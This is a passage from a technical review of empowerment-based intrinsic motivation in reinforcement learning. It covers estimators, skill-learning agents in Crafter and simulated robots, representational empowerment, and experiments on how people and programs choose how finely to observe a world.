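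Crafter has 22 achievements, such as collecting wood. The agents received no reward for them but typically unlocked seven or eight per run, compared with about 5.5 for the best earlier method that used only intrinsic rewards. Both results are supposed to come from the same amount of training, but the paper is inconsistent about the amount. The text gives one billion steps, while the list of settings gives two billion, plus 0.9 simulated steps per step to train the classifier, for a total of 3.8 billion. The achievement count covers the whole run, in which the empowerment-seeking policy acts for the first 100 steps and a random skill then acts for up to 900.

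The choice of outcome probably helped too. Many achievements are for collecting or making an item that then appears in the inventory, so the agent was learning to control much of what the score measures.

Some of the agent's behaviour was more elaborate than the score suggests. The agent gathered wood and saplings, built a crafting table and used it to make tools. Early in training, when enemies appeared at night, it also built what the paper calls a house, made of plants and crafting tables. The main example comes from one training run, and selected images from the other four show similar structures. The paper does not report how often agents built them or whether they improved survival. Placing a plant or a table uses up items, so a skill may include these actions just because they change the inventory.

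In another example from one run, the agent learned to avoid and kill zombies and skeletons. Health was not part of the outcome, but a dead agent can't affect its inventory. An agent rewarded only for staying alive learned to survive but did not learn the more complex crafting.

### Earlier ways to estimate empowerment

Estimating mutual information between high-dimensional variables is hard even for an agent that knows exactly how its world works, as *Learning Efficient Representation for Intrinsic Motivation* (2019) notes. Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the need for transition probabilities. Their agent learns from recorded experience, and its inputs are fixed action sequences. A decoder q(a|s,s′) estimates which sequence a took the agent from s to s′. For any distribution over sequences,

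I(A;S′) ≥ H(A) + average of log₂ q(a|s,s′)

with equality only if the decoder gives the exact probabilities.

Training alternates between improving the decoder and adjusting the distribution over sequences. The best distribution gives each sequence a probability proportional to 2 raised to the power of its average log₂ q. With an exact decoder, this is equivalent to the Blahut–Arimoto update. In continuous worlds, the maximisation may have no solution because the spread of the actions can grow without limit, so Mohamed and Rezende constrain the entropy of the distribution.

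Long sequences also make it hard to turn the weights into probabilities, because this requires adding up the weights of all possible sequences. Mohamed and Rezende train a network to approximate the logarithm of this sum, which is also their estimate of empowerment. The network can overestimate or underestimate it, so its output is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound.

The main alternative is to assume a channel whose capacity has a formula. Karl, Bayer and van der Smagt (2015), in *Efficient Empowerment*, took an early step in this direction with Gaussian predictions, which they tested on a pendulum with known dynamics. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization*, learn the channel from data. Neural networks encode observations and action sequences as latent vectors, which are lists of learned features, and training pushes these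 towards the relation

latent outcome = G(s) × latent action sequence + Gaussian noise

The matrix G(s) shows how strongly each pattern of actions affects the outcome from state s. With a fixed power budget, the capacity then follows from the same kind of formula as for small pushes to a physical system. This method, LatentGCE, kept a simulated pendulum upright even when the agent observed only images.

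Zhao and colleagues criticise variational bounds such as Mohamed and Rezende's as often biased, unstable in training and in need of a lot of data, and describe their own estimator as unbiased. But their estimator can be unbiased only if the learned channel is accurate. Training also determines the units of the latent vectors, and changing these units affects the capacity, just as switching from metres to millimetres does. An encoder that stretches some regions of the world more than others can change which state ranks highest.

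Ji, Lin and colleagues compared their method with both. In preliminary tests with one run each, LatentGCE gave the highest values to an upright pendulum and to the centre of a box, as it should, but Mohamed and Rezende's method did not. In the arena, agents trained by either method barely moved when the outcome was all 42 features. When the outcome was only the ball's position, neither method reliably brought the ant to the ball, and LatentGCE agents sometimes kicked the ball into a corner, where they should have less control over it.

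Neither earlier method had complete public code, so the team wrote much of both. The horizons also differed, at 30 actions for Mohamed and Rezende's method and 100 for LatentGCE. Both methods are open-loop, but that alone is unlikely to explain the failures. If the simulated physics is deterministic, feedback doesn't increase true empowerment at a given horizon, so any gap that remains at equal horizons must come from the estimates.

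### High information from tiny movements

A classifier can give a high estimate of the information that the final state carries about the skill even when the skills hardly do anything, and sometimes the estimate is correct. If one skill leaves a joint a thousandth of a degree further forward than another and the sensor is exact, the final state identifies the skill, as in Ji and colleagues' construction with targets packed into a tiny region. More training data would not lower the estimate in such cases, because it is not an error.

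In other cases the classifier has overfitted, meaning that it has learned accidents of its training data. In a continuous world every recorded final state is slightly different, so a large network can memorise which skill preceded each one. With 1,024 equally likely skills, the estimate on the recorded data would then be ten bits, even if the skills had no effect. The lower bound holds for the average over new runs, not over memorised data. In new runs the classifier's confident guesses would usually be wrong, so the estimate would be negative.

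Ji, Lin and colleagues reduce both problems by adding noise to the states while they train the classifier. In the arena, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05 per feature. With this noise, two skills whose outcomes differ by 0.01 in one feature contribute less than 0.02 bits, while two whose outcomes differ by 0.5 contribute almost a full bit. Crafter needed no added noise.

They also restrict the form of the classifier. Its score for a skill z is

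z · [φ(s₊) − φ(s₀)] / τ

where φ is a learned representation and τ is a constant. A skill therefore gets a high score only if it moves the representation in its own direction. When they replaced the difference with a general network of the same size, the reported empowerment in the 42-feature arena went up, but the ant's behaviour got worse. With the ball as the outcome, the skills barely moved the ball, which reached only 280 of the arena's 576 one-metre squares during training, compared with 539 for the standard method.

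The choice of start states also caused problems. The classifier should be trained only on skills that began in the state whose empowerment is being measured. In the 42-feature arena, this produced high information from small movements, and the ant hardly went anywhere. The standard version for the robots therefore also treats states from the middle of a run as start states, which gives the classifier more varied examples. In Crafter, however, the same shortcut made the estimates collapse, even though the agents still unlocked many achievements.

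The reward is a lower bound on information only if it includes a correction that compares the actual skill's score with those of 1,023 random skills. With this correction, the reward can't exceed log₂ 1,024, or ten bits, even where true empowerment is infinite. The correction also discourages exploration, so the standard method starts without it and phases it in. When Ji, Lin and colleagues left it out throughout training in Crafter, the agents unlocked more than nine achievements, the highest count of any version. But the reward then no longer estimated empowerment, so a high achievement count is not evidence that an agent has maximised empowerment.

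### Adding noise the agent cannot control

Adding sensor readings that show only irrelevant noise, such as a television in the corner, does not change an agent's true empowerment over a fixed number of steps. Bastankhah and colleagues tested whether trained agents learn to ignore such readings.

| World | Original observation | Added noise |
|---|---|---|
| Point moving through a maze | 2 numbers | 5 numbers |
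| Simulated ant | 29 numbers | 10 numbers |
| Robot in a kitchen | 64 × 64 colour image | 10 × 10 colour patch |

The noise had no effect on the rest of the world, but it was correlated over time, so its current value helped to predict the next one. Bastankhah and colleagues trained skills with METRA, an existing method whose objective other researchers have shown to be equivalent to one based on mutual information. They then varied one number in the observation at a time and measured how much the learned representation changed. In all three worlds, the representation was roughly a thousand or more times as sensitive to the features relevant to control as to the noise.

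In the maze, the representation also filtered out kinds of noise that had not occurred in training, and much larger networks gave similar results. The point's position was still easy to recover from the representation. Bastankhah and colleagues also froze the representations and gave them to new agents in a task with rewards. These agents did substantially better than agents that received the raw noisy observations.

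These tests measure what the representation responds to, not the value of empowerment or the error in its estimate. Their results are also compatible with the trouble in the 42-feature arena. Noise that the agent can't influence doesn't help a classifier identify which skill the agent is following. A joint's angle can help, even if it is unimportant, because it depends on the skill.

For comparison, Bastankhah and colleagues trained a representation based on bisimulation in the maze. The method pushes two states apart if their rewards differ or if a learned model predicts different futures for them. It largely ignored noise that was independent at every step but was much more sensitive to noise that was correlated over time. The learned model could predict the correlated noise, so states that differed only in noise appeared to have different futures.

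This failure comes from the learning method. If the reward doesn't depend on the noise, the coarsest bisimulation based on reward merges all states that differ only in noise, but training does not guarantee that the network finds it. The dependence on reward comes from the definition of bisimulation, and it also appeared in the maze. When the reward depended only on the point's horizontal position, the representation responded much less to its vertical position.

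Another method learns its representation by predicting which action took the agent from one observation to a later one. The representation left out the noise if the policy that collected the data had mostly ignored it, but not if that policy had reacted to it. An agent that learns skills collects its own data, so nobody has to find a suitable policy beforehand.

### Learning the world model at the same time

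So far, the designer has chosen the sensor readings. An agent that builds its own world model can also change its representation as it learns. Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025), in *From Curiosity to Competence*, compared a fixed representation with a learned one in a grid world with deadly lava and slippery ice. The agent can step forward, turn left or turn right. It starts in a corner room with a narrow exit between walls and lava.

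The first agent had a table of states, each a position and a direction, and learned the transition probabilities by counting. It computed one-step empowerment with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. When empowerment was its only reward, it stayed where it started and never died. The second agent used Dreamer, a system that learns its own states from images. Computing empowerment exactly was no longer feasible, so the reward was the mutual information between action and next state when all actions are equally likely. This agent explored the whole room but did not get through the exit.

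The first agent's behaviour makes sense given its estimates of empowerment. On ordinary floor, true one-step empowerment is log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits, even in front of a wall, because a blocked step leaves the agent's direction unchanged and a turn changes it. Leaving the start therefore can't raise true empowerment. But until the agent has tried its actions in a new state, its model predicts the same outcome for all of them, so its estimate there is zero. Moving anywhere unfamiliar would therefore lower its estimated empowerment.

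The second agent also has only three actions, so its one-step empowerment can't exceed 1.585 bits either. Its wandering may therefore reflect differences in how well it had learned to predict various parts of the room, or randomness in its behaviour. It's unclear from the comparison whether the learned representation was responsible, because the method of estimating empowerment also changed, and the second agent trained for a million steps instead of 10,000.

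Mantiuk and colleagues also added a reward for information gain, which is high where the agent expects to improve its model. This reward leads the agent to the places where its estimates of empowerment are least reliable. When rewarded with the sum of empowerment and information gain, the agent with the table of states explored most of the grid and avoided ice and lava once it had learned what they do.

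## People choosing how finely to observe

The trained agents did not choose how much detail their readings contained, but a person with a magnifying glass can. Three experiments published in September 2026 studied how people and programs make this choice. They used a form of empowerment that measures an agent's control over its own model of the world. The small examples and recalculations below are simple derivations unless a source is named.

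### Empowerment over one's own model

Zhou, Mantiuk and colleagues (2025) proposed this measure in *Agent-centric learning* and called it representational empowerment. They give the example of an agent in Minecraft that seeks control over its surroundings. It may build a wooden fortress suited to its forest, but the fortress won't help if the agent later finds itself in a desert. An agent that instead learns about materials and building techniques can use that knowledge in both places.

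Let z be the agent's current model, together with any reusable parts it has stored. The agent can edit z, for example by adding, removing, refining or combining parts. If U is a sequence of T edits and Z_T is the resulting model, representational empowerment is

R_T(z) = max over p(u) of I(U; Z_T), computed with z as the current model

The formula is the same as for ordinary empowerment, but the inputs are edits instead of actions and the outputs are models instead of states of the world. The two kinds of empowerment can differ greatly. For example, a prisoner in an empty cell has little empowerment over the world but may still be able to revise a theory in many ways.

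Zhou and colleagues illustrate the measure with small libraries of programs for playing melodies. One library contains "up" and "down", and the agent can turn each into three variants. This gives nine different libraries, but some play nearly the same melodies, so Zhou and colleagues count about six, or 2.59 bits. For a library with the more general programs "move" and "repeat", they count 18, or 4.17 bits.

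A third library contains "repeat" and a neural melody generator with 20 settings. Five settings each produce a different, predictable result, and the other 15 all choose at random between the same two styles. Zhou and colleagues give this library 3.64 bits and rank it below the second, but its channel capacity is also 4.17 bits. The 15 random settings have the same output probabilities, so they count as one option. The generator therefore has six options and "repeat" has three, which gives 18 combinations. The published value is too low because it combines the entropy of one distribution over edits with the noise of another.

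### Counting what a model can do

The first library has six variants if the agent compares what the programs do and nine if it compares how they are written. The exact formula counts every difference in form. If n edits only rename a variable in n different ways, representational empowerment is log₂ n bits, although all the resulting models support the same behaviour. The identical rooms likewise raised empowerment over states without giving the agent any useful choice.

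The 2026 experiments therefore use a version based on goals. For a model M and a list of goals, Γ(M) records for each goal whether the agent achieves it by planning with M and carrying out the plan. The goal-based version is the capacity from edits to this record:

max over p(u) of I(U; Γ(Z_T)), computed with z as the current model

Empowerment measured by which goals the agent achieves can't exceed the exact version, by the data-processing inequality. Renaming a variable doesn't change which goals the agent achieves, so the n edits that only rename a variable contribute zero bits to this measure.

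However, the capacity does not distinguish improvement from damage. Suppose a model supports three goals, and the agent can either leave it alone or delete one of three parts, each necessary for a different goal. The four choices lead to four different records, so the capacity is two bits. The capacity is also two bits if the model supports none of the goals and the agent can either leave it alone or add one of the three missing parts.

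In practice, a program that builds models can use a simpler score that counts only improvement:

(number of goals achievable with M) − λ × (cost of M)

Here each part of a model has a positive cost, and λ sets how much costs matter. If λ is small enough, no reduction in cost can make up for losing a goal, so the highest-scoring models are the lowest-cost ones among those that achieve as many goals as possible. This also explains why an agent might observe finely at first and coarsely later. It may need fine detail to discover how two things are related, but only a coarse description to use that relation.

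### When finer readings are less reliable

The data-processing inequality doesn't cover a finer sensor that is too noisy for the coarse reading to be worked out from it. Suppose an agent can set a dial to any of four positions. A coarse sensor always reports correctly whether the dial is in the lower or the upper half, which gives one bit of empowerment. A fine sensor reports the exact position with probability q and otherwise reports one of the other three at random. Its capacity is

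2 − h(q) − (1 − q) log₂ 3

where h(q) is the entropy of an event with probability q. This is 0.64 bits if the sensor is right 70% of the time and 1.37 bits if it is right 90% of the time. The fine sensor has the higher capacity only if it is right more than about 81% of the time. An agent that kept the coarse sensor and added the fine one could not lose any empowerment, but an agent that has to choose between them can.

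The sensor with the higher capacity may still be worse for a particular goal. At 90% accuracy, the fine sensor identifies the correct half of the dial only 93% of the time, while the coarse one always does. Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues discuss the general rule, a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell, in *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (2017). One channel is at least as good as another for every reward and every distribution of inputs if and only if adding noise to the first channel's output can reproduce the second. Neither dial sensor can reproduce the other this way, so which is better depends on the goal.

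A channel can carry more information than another and still be less useful for making a decision. Rauh and colleagues construct two channels, one of which carries at least as much information as the other for every distribution of inputs. In one decision problem, using the less informative channel gives an average reward of 1/2, compared with 3/8 for the more informative one, because more of its information is relevant to the decision.

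### What people try when the level of detail is fixed

Earlier experiments suggest that people value ordinary empowerment. In *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction*, Yiu, Allen and colleagues (2025) showed three machines that turn one star into another to 120 adults and 80 children aged five to ten. On one machine, the slot determined whether the new star was small, medium or big. Another always made the same size, and the third made a random size. The first machine gives log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits, of empowerment over size, while the other two give none. When asked which machine they would keep for making new things, 75% of adults and 49% of children chose the first. For play, 59% of adults chose it, but the children had no clear preference.

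Yiu and colleagues also argue that a more accurate causal model necessarily increases empowerment. However, an agent's calculated empowerment can fall as its model becomes more accurate. For example, a customer who discovers that only one button on a drinks machine works once a coin is inserted has to lower their estimate of their empowerment.

Dai and Gopnik (2025), in *Understand Intrinsic Motivation in Causal Learning Through Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*, studied how about 40 adults looked for a hidden rule by combining coloured objects in a virtual pot. Participants favoured combinations with high empowerment more strongly than they favoured those with high information gain. Participants whose choices had higher empowerment were also better at later predicting the results of new combinations. But the three measures of exploration together improved the prediction of test scores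 only marginally (p = 0.084). In a second experiment with 40 adults and a machine that responded unreliably to certain features, both empowerment and information gain predicted learning.

### The alchemy task

The first of the 2026 experiments also let participants choose the level of detail. Seventy adults explored a world with eight variables, labelled as properties such as colour and temperature, and nine hidden causal links between them. Each variable had an underlying value from 1 to 16, which participants never saw. At every step they chose whether to observe values at a coarse level (high or low), a medium level (four ranges) or a fine level (eight ranges). Finer levels were noisier. They then moved one variable up or down by one range and saw what else changed.

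Each of the four tasks used three or four of the variables. After up to 20 steps, participants drew the causal links they thought they had found and tried to reach two goals.

Participants chose the medium level on 43% of steps, the fine level on 38% and the coarse level on 19%. From the first task to the last, medium choices rose from 35% to 46% and coarse choices fell from 25% to 17%, while the share of fine choices did not change reliably. Within a task, coarse choices rose from 18% in the first half to 22% in the second, which fits the idea that people first look for detail and then discard some of it.

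Participants who used the medium level more often also achieved more goals, while use of the coarse level was unrelated to success. Using the medium level may not have caused the success, because individual participants did not reliably do better in the tasks where they used it more. People who are good at such tasks may tend to choose the medium level.

### Which rule predicted the choices?

The experimenters compared three rules for both decisions: one based on goals, one based on controllable states of the world and one based on information gain. The best combination used goals to predict the level of observation and controllable states to predict the intervention. Most of the improvement came from the rule for the level of observation.

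However, the improvement was small. Participants repeated their previous level on 67% of steps. A model of such habits and individual preferences raised the log-likelihood of their choices of level by 928 over random guessing, and adding the goal-based rule raised it by about 12 more. To apply the rules, the experimenters also had to reconstruct what each participant believed at every step. Across 12 ways of doing this, the median improvement from the goal-based rule was near zero. The evidence that controllable states guided the interventions was also inconclusive.

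The rule the experimenters tested is also closer to ordinary empowerment than its name suggests. It measures the mutual information between possible interventions and the goals they would achieve, given the participant's current model, so its inputs are actions in the world, not edits to a model. Its outcomes are restricted to a list of goals, much as the simulated ant's outcome can be restricted to the position of the ball.

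The rival rule based on controllable states is not the channel capacity either. For each level of observation it computes

log₂ Σ B^reach(u), with the sum running over interventions u

where B is the number of ranges and reach(u) is the number of variables that intervention u can affect. This score ignores noise, so it prefers the fine level even if fine readings are useless. True empowerment over noisy readings can favour a coarser level, as the dial showed. The comparison therefore counts against this score but not against empowerment over states in general.

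Other theories also predict that people will avoid unnecessary detail. Kinney and Lombrozo, in *Building compressed causal models of the world*, propose that people balance how compact a causal model is against how informative it is. The alchemy analysis did not include this trade-off among its three rules. In *Beyond Suboptimality* (2025), participants identified the most common colour in an array of circles. When the task was easy, a model that kept only the single most probable colour fitted their choices best. As the task demanded more, the best-fitting model kept two colours, and then the probabilities of all four. This result supports the idea that people avoid unnecessary detail, but it comes from a different kind of task and does not test whether people maximise empowerment.

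### Simulations with known rules

To test the rules directly, the experimenters built simulated learners and assigned each a rule. The learners faced 30 random causal networks with ten variables each and could make 1,000 interventions per task. In the main comparison, the medium level was the most reliable. The table shows the learners' F1 scores for recovering causal links in tasks they had not trained on. F1 is 1 if a learner finds every link and no false ones.

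| Rule for the level of observation | Rule for the intervention | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Controllable states | 0.703 |
| Goals | Information gain | 0.596 |
| Goals | Goals | 0.592 |
| Goals | Random | 0.507 |
| Information gain | Controllable states | 0.425 |
| Random | Controllable states | 0.376 |
| Controllable states | Controllable states | 0.120 |

The choice of level mattered more than the choice of intervention, by roughly three to one according to the experimenters. Replacing each rule with information gain gives a ratio of 2.6, but random choice gives only 1.7.

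A learner that always used the medium level and intervened at random scored 0.708, about as well as the best combination. The goal-based rule was useful in this setting because it often selected a good level without advance information about which one was reliable. It selected the medium level on 63% of steps, and the fine level on 97% when that level was the most reliable.

The rule failed when the coarse level was the most reliable. It chose the fine level on 91% of steps and its F1 was 0.139, while a learner that always used the coarse level scored 0.520. The experimenters explain that a learner with 1,000 interventions can average out the noise in fine readings and gain more distinguishable values. But learners that always used the fine level scored only 0.185, so averaging did not recover most of the links. When the experimenters made the medium level much noisier and allowed only 20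 interventions, the rule chose the coarse level on 59% of steps, but its F1 was still only 0.176. A level that offers control over many possible goals may therefore be poor for discovering the causal structure.

### Choosing the vocabulary of a planning model

In the last experiment, a language model proposed new concepts, such as "locked", and new actions, such as "acquire the key, then proceed", for a planning program. The program kept a proposal only if it worked reliably and made enough more goals achievable to justify adding it. The experiment used two kinds of grid world, BabyAI and a game modelled on Zelda.

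With the resulting library, the program succeeded in 47% of attempts in new BabyAI worlds and 48% in new Zelda worlds. A version that kept every reliable proposal succeeded in only 3% and 6%. WorldCoder, an existing system that writes its world model as program code and has no way to discard old parts, succeeded in 38% of attempts in Zelda. It also stored more code than the program did, with 18.3 kilobytes compared to 8.0 in BabyAI and 7.1 compared to 4.4 in Zelda. Each result comes from three runs.

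Without the goal-based test, the program had no way to choose among reliable proposals. The comparison therefore shows that selection helped, but not that this criterion is better than another, such as keeping whatever the program uses most often. The criterion was the number of newly achievable goals minus costs, and the program never calculated a channel capacity.

Which concepts the program keeps depends on the list of goals. In one of the new BabyAI worlds, for example, the agent had to put two pairs of objects next to each other, and every method succeeded less than 15% of the time. During training, the language model had sometimes proposed the concept "next to", but all the goals it had set for practice involved a single object or the agent itself. None required "next to", so the program gave the concept no value and discarded it.
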